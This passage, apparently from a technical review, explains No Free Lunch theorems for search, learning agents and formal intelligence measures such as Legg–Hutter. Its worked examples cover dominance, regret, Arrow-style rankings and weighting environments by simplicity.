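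Everitt and colleagues also note that exploiting a free lunch on a fixed measure can require a more sophisticated optimiser. For example, suppose the functions 210, 021 and 102 are equally weighted and the aim is to find the 2 in as few probes as possible. The 2 appears once at each point, so every fixed order needs two probes on average. An adaptive optimiser can start at the left and use the value there to choose its next probe. If it finds a 0, the 2 is in the middle, and if it finds a 1, the 2 is at the right. It needs one probe on the first function and two on each of the others, an average of about 1.67.

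Fixing the optimisers in advance also allows more ties. The left-to-right optimiser of the previous section and the adaptive one, which jumps to the right after a 0, tie on {001, 010}. Each produces 0, 0, 1 on one function and 0, 1, 0 on the other, so they score equally on the set under any measure. The right-to-left optimiser does better than both. McDermott traces this "focused" version of the theorem to Whitley and Rowe, and a narrower one, which also fixes the measures, to Joyce and Herrmann. The sets on which the fixed optimisers tie can be much smaller than closed sets, so they are harder to dismiss as full of absurd functions. But McDermott knows of no example in which anyone has shown that people want to optimise the functions on which a favoured method loses.

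### Continuous search spaces

In many practical problems, the candidates vary continuously, as temperatures or doses do. Auger and Teytaud concluded that No Free Lunch fails for such problems. There is no uniform weighting over infinitely many functions, so they asked whether all optimisers perform equally well on a function drawn at random from some distribution.

Alabert and colleagues re-examined this question for real-valued functions on the interval from 0 to 1 and found two cases in which all optimisers perform equally well. In the first, the function's values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at another, however close. In the second, the function is a random constant, so every point has the same value.

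A technical condition called *measurability* rules out the case of independent values. Roughly, it ensures that the random function can be averaged over an interval. Averaging infinitely many independent values would cancel all their randomness, and Alabert and colleagues use this to prove that the value at almost every point cannot be random.

If the values also have finite variance, only constant functions remain. Two optimisers can begin with any two different pairs of points, so a tie requires every pair to be equally correlated. Measurability then forces the correlation to approach one as two points move together. Every pair must therefore have a correlation of one, so the function has the same value at any two points with probability one. Alabert and colleagues accept Auger and Teytaud's theorem but find a gap in its proof, because one step confuses the randomness of the function with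 that of the optimiser.

Rowe and colleagues had objected to the probabilistic approach itself. Closure under permutation also makes sense for infinite sets, and they proved a version of the closure theorem for search spaces of any size, with restrictions on which optimisers or measures it covers. In their view, the failure in continuous spaces reflects the limits of probability theory, not a lack of symmetry.

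An example from Alabert and colleagues shows the difference. A fair coin toss sets the function's value to 0 or 1 at every point of the interval except one, where 0 has a probability of two thirds. Every function with values 0 and 1 is possible, and the set of all such functions is closed. Yet an optimiser that starts at the exceptional point is more likely to get a 0 on its first evaluation than one that starts elsewhere. The dispute is therefore largely about what "No Free Lunch" should mean. A score that averages performance depends on the weighting as well as on the set of functions, so the probabilistic result is the relevant one here. Alabert and colleagues require a tie on every measure of performance, but they note that further ties might exist if only the lowest value found matters.

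### Self-play

All these results assume that performance is calculated from the values an optimiser has observed. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready show that without this assumption, optimisers can perform differently even when all functions have equal weight. They study self-play, in which players train against one another to produce a champion that later faces an outside opponent. The champion's score is its payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply, which the training games may not have included.

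They illustrate this with a champion that has two strategies and an opponent that has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations of strategy and reply has a payoff of either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. The trainer has time for two training games, then picks the strategy with the better expected score.

Testing both replies to one strategy gives a higher average score than testing one reply to each strategy. If the trainer tests both replies to the first strategy, both pay 1 with probability 1/4, and the trainer keeps that strategy, which scores 1. Otherwise the trainer switches to the untested strategy, which scores 0.625 on average. The overall average is about 0.72. If the trainer instead tests one reply to each strategy, at least one tested reply pays 1 with probability 3/4. The trainer picks a strategy whose tested reply paid 1, and it scores 0.75 on average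 because its other reply is equally likely to pay 1/2 or 1. If neither tested reply pays 1, the score is 1/2, so the overall average is about 0.69.

Wolpert and Macready argue that ordinary biological evolution does not offer this kind of free lunch, because it does not select a champion for a later contest. But optimisers may no longer perform equally if the aim is to design an organism that will survive a future upheaval in its ecosystem, because its survival would depend on conditions that the search has not tested.

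### The size of a free lunch

In ordinary search, the three functions on three points with a single 1 are enough for a free lunch. Let 100 have weight 1/2, and 010 and 001 weight 1/4 each. The aim is to find the 1 in as few probes as possible. Every probe before that returns 0, so every deterministic optimiser in effect follows a fixed order. Its average number of probes depends only on when it probes the left point.

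| When it probes the left point | Calculation | Average number of probes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Second | 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/4 | 2 |
| Third | 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 | 2.25 |

With equal weights, every order needs two probes on average. A random order needs two on average whatever the weights are. With the unequal weights here, the best order needs a quarter of a probe fewer than random search on average, and the worst needs a quarter more.

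The gap between the best and worst orders can be almost any size. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the best order needs 1.99 probes on average and the worst needs 2.01. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, they need 1.03 and 2.97. Neither weighting is block uniform, and almost no weighting is, so a free lunch on some measure is nearly always available. But knowing that a weighting isn't block uniform is not enough to tell which optimiser gains or whether the gain is large enough to matter.

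## Does the result apply to agents and to intelligence scores?

Unlike an optimiser in black-box search, an agent can change what happens next and can repeat an action that brought a reward. Replying to critics in 2007, Legg and Hutter argued that the existing No Free Lunch theorems did not apply to their intelligence measure because it weights environments unequally. They allowed that another such theorem might limit how well agents can score on the measure, but they knew of none.

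A year later, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard proved that all agents tie on a score like theirs if no environment ever returns to an earlier state and all environments of the same size have the same weight. Hibbard published a journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, in 2011.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard's environments are *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is in one of finitely many states at each step, and a table gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each combination of state and action. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the state. It acts for a fixed number of steps, and its performance is a weighted average of its rewards, so rewards at different steps can count differently.

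To combine the environments, Hibbard chooses a smallest and a largest number of states and gives each size a total weight, which all machines of that size share equally. This total can be greater for larger sizes. Finally, Hibbard assumes that a machine never enters the same state twice, so it needs at least as many states as there are steps. Every agent's score is then the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half.

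The proof pairs machines that differ in one reward. For any state s and action a, each machine that gives reward 0 for a in s has exactly one partner, which gives reward 1 there and has an otherwise identical table. The partner is the same size, and it also never repeats a state, because the rewards don't affect which state comes next.

Suppose the same agent interacts with both machines in a pair. Until it takes action a in state s, it sees the same observations and rewards on both. The probability that it first takes this action in this state at any given step is therefore the same on both machines. Afterwards it may behave differently on the two machines, because it has received different rewards. But neither machine will enter state s again, so the entry that differs can't affect any later reward.

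An agent that takes action a in state s is therefore equally likely to receive 0 or 1 across the pair. This is true for every state, action and step, so the average reward at each step is one half whatever the agent does. With more than two possible rewards, the proof replaces the pairs with larger groups, each containing one machine for each value of the entry.

In symbols, let F be the set of machines of one size and R the set of rewards. Let P(s, a | i, f) be the probability that, at step i, machine f is in state s and the agent takes action a. Then for every reward r,

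$$\sum_{s,a}\;\sum_{f \text{ pays } r \text{ at } (s,a)} P(s,a \mid i,f) \;=\; \frac{|F|}{|R|}$$

The left side is the expected number of machines on which the agent receives r at step i. The right side doesn't depend on the agent.

The proof changes only rewards, so the tie holds even if all the machines have the same states, transitions and observations. An agent would gain no advantage on average from knowing exactly where each action leads, because it could not use the rewards it has seen to predict later ones.

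### Two actions and two steps

A small example shows how much the ban on repeated states matters. An agent chooses left or right twice and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each choice. It sees only its rewards.

Suppose first that each reward can depend on all the actions so far. An environment then has one entry for each of the two possible first actions and one for each of the four possible pairs of actions. Each of these six entries is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments. If all 64 have equal weight, any deterministic policy receives each of the reward pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in exactly 16 of them, so its average total reward is 1.

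Now suppose that each action has a fixed payoff, the same at both steps. There are only four such environments, and a single-state machine can produce each of them. The table gives the total reward of three policies that all start with left.

| Payoff of left, right | Stay after a win, switch after a loss | Always left | Switch after a win, stay after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
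| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The four environments have equal weight, yet the policies no longer tie. The policy that stays after a win and switches after a loss does best because what it learns at the first step is still true at the second. Its advantage grows with more steps. Over ten, it averages 7.25, while always choosing left averages 5 and the reverse policy averages 2.75.

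Hibbard's pairing fails here because the agent can use the same entry twice. If two of these environments differ only in the reward for left, the agent that stays after a win chooses left again at the second step when that reward was 1, but never when it was 0. It therefore uses high entries more often than low ones, and the two values no longer balance. In the search theorem, the ban on repeats only stopped optimisers from wasting probes on values they already knew. An agent that collects a reward at every step can gain by returning to a known value.

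The 64 environments include the four, in which the earlier actions make no difference. The learner's total over all 64 must be 64, and it earns 5 of that in these four, so it averages 59/60 in the other 60. The reverse rule earns 3 in the four and averages 61/60 in the rest. The learner's advantage in the four therefore disappears when all 64 are weighted equally. Someone who includes only environments with fixed payoffs favours agents that learn, even if they weight those environments equally.

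Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states as realistic because, by the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always under way somewhere, so the universe never returns to exactly the same state. But the ban alone doesn't produce a tie. Adding a clock to each of the four fixed-payoff environments turns it into a machine that never repeats a state, since "left at step one" and "left at step two" become separate entries in its table. The learner still wins, because the two entries always agree. A tie also requires the set to include, with equal weight, the machines in which they disagree.

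Hibbard similarly concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict, because under the equal weighting an environment's past behaviour gives no information about its future behaviour. People predict in a world that never exactly repeats itself by noticing that a new situation resembles an old one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) finds the same assumption, that there is no regularity to exploit, in the No Free Lunch theorems for learning.

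### Agents without memory

Agents can still tie in environments with fixed rules if they cannot remember anything. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), considers environments with n states and m actions, in which fixed probabilities determine where each action leads from each state. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent sees which state it is in. They weight all possible transition probabilities uniformly and compare policies that always take the same action in the same state.

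There are mⁿ such policies, and Harwood and colleagues prove that each is the single best policy in an equal share of the environments. With three states and two actions, each of the eight policies is best in one eighth of them. The proof takes two policies and, in every state where they choose different actions, swaps the transition probabilities of those two actions. One policy then behaves in the new environment exactly as the other did in the old one. Since the swap maps the set of environments onto itself without changing volumes, the two policies are best in equal shares of it and have the same average performance.

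Harwood and colleagues leave agents with memory for future work, but a simple case shows that the tie does not extend to them. Suppose one state gives a reward and the other does not. The agent tries left in the rewarding state and moves to the other state. Under the uniform weighting, the chance that left would keep it in the rewarding state next time is now one in three, while the chance for right, which it has not tried, is still one in two. If the agent returns to the rewarding state, a memoryless policy has to choose left again, but an agent with memory can switch to right, which will do better on average.

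### Infinitely many environments

Hibbard's equal weights require a finite set of machines. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment that a computer program can describe. One can list these environments by listing the programs, but the list is infinite, so equal weights are impossible.

The weights must also shrink towards zero. If they sum to at most one, no more than a hundred environments can have a weight of 1% or more. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments carry 99.9% of the total. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that Legg and Hutter's weights make a single simple environment count for far more than all environments above some level of complexity combined, which is not how people judge human intelligence. A finite set of environments has a different drawback, because two agents that earn the maximum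 in every environment get the same score even if one would do better in harder environments.

Averaging over the first N environments on the list and letting N grow keeps the weights equal at each step, but the result depends on the order of the list, so choosing the order has the same effect as choosing weights. Suppose agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0 in infinitely many environments, and the scores are reversed in infinitely many others. If the list alternates between the two kinds, each agent averages one half. If the same environments are reordered to put two of A's successes before each of B's, A averages two thirds and B one third.

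The set of environments that Harwood and colleagues study is also infinite, but they weight it uniformly. They can do this because their environments form a continuous region, like the points in a square, and "uniform" means that parts of equal volume have equal weight. Any single environment has a weight of zero. Which parts have equal volume depends on how one describes the environments. For example, if a transition probability p is uniform between 0 and 1, then p² is not uniform, because it is below one quarter half of the time. Legg and Hutter's environments form a list, so this method doesn't work for them.

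The weights on an infinite list of environments can't all be equal, but every agent can still get the same score. Suppose we extend the 64 environments to any number of steps, with each reward depending on all the actions so far. There are 4 environments with one step, 64 with two, 16,384 with three, and so on. Suppose also that the one-step environments equally share a total weight of 1/2, the two-step ones 1/4, the three-step ones 1/8, and so on, and that the score is the average reward per step. Each short environment then has far more weight than each long one, but every agent scores one half at every length and therefore one half overall.

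### What it means to privilege some environments

The claim that an intelligence measure must privilege some environments can therefore mean three things. First, it can mean the arithmetical fact that infinitely many environments on a list cannot all have equal weight. This applies to every measure over such a list, including the useless one just described, but it gives no reason to favour simple environments, learnable ones, or any other kind. The constraint does not arise for a finite set of environments.

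It can also mean that under complete symmetry, the score can't distinguish between agents. If a set contains every possible assignment of rewards, all weighted equally, every agent gets the same score. Distinguishing between agents requires giving up some of this symmetry. One way is to leave out some environments and weight the rest equally, as the four fixed-payoff environments show.

The third possible meaning concerns existing rankings. If one agent scores higher than another, the set or the weights must treat differently some environments that full symmetry would treat alike. For search, Igel and Toussaint found the exact requirement, which is that some pair of functions that take the same values equally often must have different weights. For Hibbard's machines, the pairing argument implies that some two machines with the same transitions and observations but different rewards must have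 different weights, counting any machine outside the set as having weight zero.

So it is always fair to ask which environments were given more weight in a ranking, and why. For example, if actions that were rewarded yesterday are usually rewarded today, a test designer has good reason to give environments with steady rewards more weight than those in which rewards change at random. The theorem shows that a ranking depends on the choice of weights, but not whether that choice is arbitrary.

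### Is generality relative to a distribution of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a stronger conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with very broad abilities. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation among an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time. The agent must satisfy nine axioms to qualify. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a threshold on a large enough share of tasks, for example a score of at least 0.8 on 95% of them. Other axioms require it to improve on new tasks through experience with earlier ones, and to perform better with external tools than without them. Majumdar concludes that if no distribution is specified, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

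Much of this conclusion follows from the definition. If AGI is defined as a relation that includes a distribution, a claim that omits the distribution is incomplete, just as "Lyon is south of" is incomplete without a second place. Majumdar also argues from the No Free Lunch theorem for learning that no general learning ability exists independently of a distribution, but this applies the known result, with its uniform average, and doesn't prove a new one.

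The paper does offer proofs of several further claims, but some establish less than Majumdar says. To show that an agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another, Majumdar puts all the probability first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. With a threshold between the two scores, the agent passes the breadth axiom in the first case and fails it in the second. Failing one axiom disqualifies the agent, but qualifying requires passing all nine, and the proof doesn't check the axioms about improvement. An agent that does well on its only task may have gained nothing from earlier experience or tools.

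Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. But the proof works by adding probability to a task the agent fails, and the amount added must exceed the failure rate the axiom allows. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%. Moving 1% of the probability onto tasks it fails raises its failure rate to at most 2%, and it would take a shift of about 4% for the agent to lose its status. Only an agent already at the limit can lose it after an arbitrarily small shift. The proof of a theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. It counts any harm from a change to the tasks as a violation, but the axiom tolerates harm to a certain share of tasks, so the last step works only if that share is zero.

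Another of Majumdar's theorems is correct but doesn't support the conclusion Majumdar draws from it. For a finite family of tasks, the lowest average score an agent can get under any distribution is its score on its worst task, because the least favourable distribution puts all the probability on that task. Majumdar infers that no claim to AGI can rest on passing a fixed threshold under every distribution. But if an agent scores at least 0.9 on every task in the family, its average is at least 0.9 under every distribution. Such a claim still depends on which tasks are in the family and how they are scored, but not on how they are weighted.

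## Can agents be compared without weighting environments?

If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it seems safe to call the first agent better without weighting the environments. The first agent then *dominates* the second, and an agent that no other agent dominates is *Pareto optimal*. In the three-environment example, neither agent dominates, because A scores higher in the first environment and B scores higher in the third.

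### Dominance

Dominance can rank agents over a small set of environments. In the four environments with fixed payoffs, the learner that stays after a win and switches after a loss dominates the agent that always chooses left, because it earns more when only right pays and the same otherwise. This dominance ends if we add one more of the 64 environments, in which left pays nothing the first time and 1 the second time, and right pays nothing. There, the learner switches to right after its loss and earns 0, while the other agent earns 1.

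All agents have the same average over the 64 environments. An agent that dominated another would have a higher average, so no agent dominates another. The same argument applies to any finite set of environments in which all agents tie under equal weights.

Agents do not all tie under Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every computable environment, but dominance cannot rank any agent above another across those environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so even the best learner does not dominate an agent that repeats one action forever.

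The proof starts by assuming that some agent Q dominates an agent P. Q must then score higher than P in at least one environment, so at some point the two choose different actions after the same history. We can then construct an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history and makes all later rewards depend only on the next action. If that action is the one P would take, every later reward is 1, and otherwise every later reward is 0. P and Q receive the same rewards up to that action, but only P receives any afterwards. Q therefore scores lower than P in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that Q dominates P.

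The new environment is computable even if P is not, because a program for it stores only one finite history and one action. The environment also has only finitely many states, so the theorem still holds if the class is restricted to finite-state environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, using an environment that rewards an action P takes with higher probability than Q does.

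In 2002, Hutter had already proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that agents like AIXI are Pareto optimal. This holds because AIXI has the highest possible weighted total, and an agent that dominated it would have a higher one. Hutter correctly presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for being optimal, but the theorem shows that every other agent meets it too.

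Even where dominance ranks some agents, a small loss in one environment stops an agent from dominating another, however many large gains it makes elsewhere. Hutter noted in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a large improvement in many environments may be worth a slight decline in a few, and proposed a "balanced" version of Pareto optimality that allows such exchanges. This version needs weights, because it multiplies each gain or loss by the environment's weight before adding them up. An agent is optimal in this sense exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score.

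Dominance ranks more pairs of agents if early mistakes don't rule out success. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, studies predictors that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guess the next digit. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. One that always guesses 1 succeeds on the sequences that are all 1s from some point on. One that always guesses that the last digit will repeat succeeds on those and also on the sequences that are all 0s from some point on, so it dominates the first predictor.

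Belot proves that for every predictor, another succeeds on all the same sequences and more, so no predictor is best. Every predictor also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess and succeeds on none of the same sequences. The repeater's twin succeeds on sequences that eventually settle into alternating between 0 and 1.

These comparisons need no weights, but they depend on ignoring any finite number of mistakes. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, the predictor that always guesses 1 makes one mistake, while the repeater makes two if its first guess is 1. The repeater therefore no longer dominates if the number of mistakes matters.

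### Worst cases

A cautious judge might compare agents by their lowest scores. In the three-environment example, B would win with a minimum of 0.3 against A's 0.1. This amounts to putting all the weight on each agent's own worst environment, the third for A and the first for B. A would lose even if it scored a perfect 1 in the other two environments.

Every agent's minimum reward over all computable environments is 0, because one of these environments never gives any reward. Excluding that environment, on the ground that no agent could do better in it, changes little. For any agent whose first action is fixed, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Each such agent's minimum is therefore still 0, however well it learns in other environments.

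An agent can improve its worst case by acting at random. Suppose there are two actions, and one environment gives reward only after the first and another only after the second. An agent that tosses a coin expects half the maximum reward in both, so a comparison of worst cases across these two environments would rank it above every agent that acts predictably. This advantage shrinks in longer tests. If an environment requires ten correct choices in a row before it gives any reward, the coin-tosser has one chance in 1,024 of getting it. No agent can do better than that in all 1,024 versions of the test, so every agent's worst case approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

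### Regret

An agent can score low because no policy could earn much reward in its environment. *Regret* corrects for this by subtracting the agent's expected reward from the highest expected reward any policy could achieve in the same environment. In an environment that never gives any reward, every agent has zero regret.

Comparing agents by regret still requires combining environments. Suppose the best possible scores in the three-environment example are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. A's regrets are then 0, 0 and 0.7, and B's are 0.6, 0 and 0, so B has the smaller maximum regret. But if the best possible score in the first environment were 1, B's maximum regret would rise to 0.7 and the two would tie, even though neither agent had changed its behaviour. Averaging the regrets ranks the agents the same way as averaging their scores with the same weights, because the best possible scores contribute the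 same amount to both agents' average regrets.

Theorists often ask instead whether an agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time. No agent achieves this in every computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two environments. In the first, one initial action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to 0 forever, while the second environment swaps the two actions. Any first action therefore risks a mistake that the agent can never repair.

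The goal becomes achievable if the environments allow recovery from mistakes. Roughly, this means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy can expect nearly as much reward from then on as one that behaved well all along, with the gap shrinking to zero over time. In such environments, and with suitable discounting, any agent whose expected future reward approaches the optimum has an average regret that falls to zero. However, this holds only for a restricted set of environments, and the standard does not rank the agents that meet it, even if some take much longer than others.

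The ranking of two agents can depend on how long the test lasts. In an example adapted from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a gambling machine has 101 arms. The first always pays 0.99, one of the other hundred always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that always pulls the first arm loses 0.01 per pull compared with the best policy. An agent that tries the other arms in random order until it finds the best one loses about 50 on average, then loses nothing more. The first agent has lost much less after 100 pulls, the two are about level after 5,000, and the second is ahead after that. Each agent's expected loss is the same wherever the best arm is, so weighting the hundred possible machines differently would not change these results.

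An agent can still learn to act almost optimally from wherever it has ended up, even with no restriction on the environments. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap where rewards are low and the best policy is simple.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Wolpert and Macready say there is a *head-to-head minimax distinction* between two optimisers when one beats the other by some margin on at least one function but never loses by that margin. Bob has this advantage over Ann in the earlier example, since he beats her by two points on one function and never loses by two. Wolpert speculated in 2020 that such distinctions might eventually justify cross-validation, the practice of choosing whichever method best predicts data held back from training. Under equal weights, cross-validation does no better on average than choosing the method that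 predicts the held-back data worst.

This definition does not produce a ranking. One optimiser might win by exactly three points somewhere and never lose by exactly three, while the other wins by exactly two somewhere and never loses by exactly two. Each would then have a distinction in its favour. Comparing only the largest margins settles that case, but with more than two optimisers it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

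Suppose there are three possible functions, 201, 120 and 012, where the digits are the values at the left, middle and right points. Each optimiser probes one point and scores the value it finds. Probing the left beats probing the middle by two on 201 and loses by one on each of the other two functions. Probing the middle has the same advantage over probing the right, and probing the right has it over probing the left, so these advantages form a cycle. Counting wins gives a cycle in the opposite direction, since the middle beats the left on two of the three functions, the right beats the middle on two, and the left beats the right on two.

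Elections can produce circles like this too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Suppose a voting rule works for every possible combination of preferences, always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that if there are at least three candidates and finitely many voters, one voter's preferences decide the outcome under any such rule.

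*(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) adapts Arrow's proof to learning from several environments. A set of environments is decisive if agreement among its members settles the ranking. The set of all environments is decisive, by unanimity, and the proof shows that every decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set. With finitely many environments, repeating this step leaves a single environment that determines the ranking. Alexander shows that this would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any deterministic agent, another agent could replay the same actions without looking at its observations or rewards and get the same score in that environment.

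If there are infinitely many environments, agents can be compared by a rule in which no single environment decides the result. The rule requires an *ultrafilter*, which is a collection of "winning" sets of environments. One agent ranks above another if it does better in every environment in a winning set. For any set of environments, exactly one of the set and its complement is winning. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why the overlap of two winning sets must also be winning. Suppose agent A does better than B throughout one winning set, and B does better than C throughout another. A consistent ranking must then put A above C, but A is only sure to do better than C in the environments that belong to both sets.

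Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but they cannot give an explicit example of one. If such an ultrafilter ranks the agents, results in any finite number of environments make no difference. If A wins in every odd-numbered environment and B in every even-numbered one, the choice of ultrafilter decides which agent ranks higher. The ultrafilter acts as a weighting that gives each set of environments a weight of either 1 or 0.

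Arrow's theorem does not rule out weighted sums, because they use the margin of each win as well as which agent won. In the three-environment example, each agent gets one vote and the third environment is a tie. A weighted sum also counts that A wins by 0.6 and loses by 0.7.

### Profiles and partial rankings

A tester can also publish the whole list of scores, or *profile*, without adding them up. This keeps information that would be lost in a total. For example, the left-to-right and adaptive optimisers tie on every equally weighted average, but someone who expects smooth functions can still use their profiles to choose between them.

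Unless one agent dominates, a profile leaves the reader to decide which is better. The choice of environments can also introduce hidden weights. If a profile lists nine kinds of number puzzle and one negotiation, a reader who counts wins gives puzzles nine times the weight of negotiation. A profile can't list infinitely many environments, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

Readers can learn more from a profile by working out which weightings favour each agent. In the three-environment example, the agents tie in the second environment, so A wins exactly when the first weight is more than 7/6 of the third. Two people who disagree about the weights can therefore agree that A is better, as long as both their weightings meet this condition.

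A weaker agreement may not be enough to rank the agents. Suppose people agree only that the first environment matters at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third. A's overall lead is a weighted sum of its leads in each environment, so we need to check only the extreme weightings. A leads by 0.6 if the first environment has all the weight and by 0.3 if the first two share it equally. But B leads by 0.033 if all three count equally, so the ranking still depends on the exact weights.

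Counting the weightings under which each agent wins still requires a choice of weights. If every combination of the three weights is equally likely, A wins with a probability of 6/13, or about 46%, which seems to favour B. But that assumption gives each environment an average weight of one third. Wolpert proved the corresponding result for search, that all optimisers perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible weightings. An optimiser that does better under some weightings must therefore do correspondingly worse under the rest.

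Partial rankings are the most informative of these options because they make disagreements between weightings explicit. If every weighting is allowed, one agent ranks above another only when it dominates the other, which never happens across all computable environments. If only one weighting is allowed, every pair is ranked or tied. Anyone who wants to rank more pairs than dominance allows has to exclude some environments or some weightings, and needs a reason for doing so. Worst-case scores and votes involve a similar choice, but it is less explicit.

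## What does weighting environments by simplicity achieve?

Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that can be described by shorter programs. Equal weights, which may seem fairer, depend on what one counts as a possibility. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone who knows nothing else could give equal weight to each possible number of black balls drawn, from 0 to 1,000, or to each possible sequence of colours. With equal weight on numbers, drawing 500 black balls and drawing 1,000 each have a probability of about 0.1%. With equal weight on sequences, drawing 500 has a probability of about 2.5%, while drawing 1,000 has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because only one sequence is entirely black.

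The choice of weighting affects predictions. After ten black balls in a row, the next ball still has a one-half chance of being black if all sequences have equal weight. If each possible number of black balls has equal weight, shared equally among the sequences with that number, the chance is 11/12. But an optimiser looking for a white ball among the 1,000 draws would gain nothing from this second weighting, because it is block uniform.

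Everitt and colleagues propose giving equal weight to programs. Suppose a machine reads strings of 20 bits, and a certain program occupies only the first 5. The other 15 bits can be anything, so one string in 32 runs this program. A 10-bit program is run by one string in 1,024. In general, a program of n bits has a 2⁻ⁿ share of the strings, which is also the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A function's weight is the total share of all the programs that produce it. The shortest program contributes most, and the total is within a constant factor of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This weighting is called the *universal distribution* and goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964.

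A preference for simple functions follows from treating programs equally, but that doesn't make it neutral. If a separate coin toss set each of a function's values, equal weight on functions would be correct. Everitt and colleagues instead base their argument on the assumption that a computer program generated the function. The preference also depends on the programming language, because program lengths vary between languages.

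The case against weighting functions equally is stronger than the case for any particular alternative. Almost all functions, like almost all strings, are incompressible. Of the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 points, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) has a description more than 10% shorter than its full list of values. An optimiser could perform perfectly on all of these compressible functions and its uniform average would hardly change, because that average in effect measures performance on noise.

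### The Legg–Hutter measure

The Legg–Hutter measure applies the universal distribution to environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. "Computable" means that a program can calculate the probability of every response, so an environment may still behave randomly. V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats this measure as the prototype of a larger family that allows any non-negative weights in place of 2⁻ᴷ.

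The weights have a finite sum because the reference machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. Suppose the only valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Tossing a coin for each bit produces exactly one of them, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Kraft's inequality states that the probabilities for any such set of programs add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight is the probability of its shortest program, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1. If every string of bits were a valid program for a different environment, the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

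Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already do this by counting 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

The simplest explanation can be wrong in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes". A player who has not noticed the pattern might survive by luck. But a program for this game has to include the trap, so it would normally be longer than a program for a game in which "Yes" always wins. The measure therefore gives more weight to the game in which the sensible answer succeeds.

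Legg and Hutter argue that the measure ranks simple agents in a reasonable order. An agent that records which actions have been rewarded after each observation should score higher than one that acts at random. If it also remembers its previous action, it can succeed in an environment that rewards it only for changing its action. Planning one step further helps in an environment with a playground slide, where resting gives a small reward and climbing gives none until the agent slides down. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting twice. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight. These arguments are informal, and none of the agents dominates another, so the order depends on the weights.

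### Learning from examples

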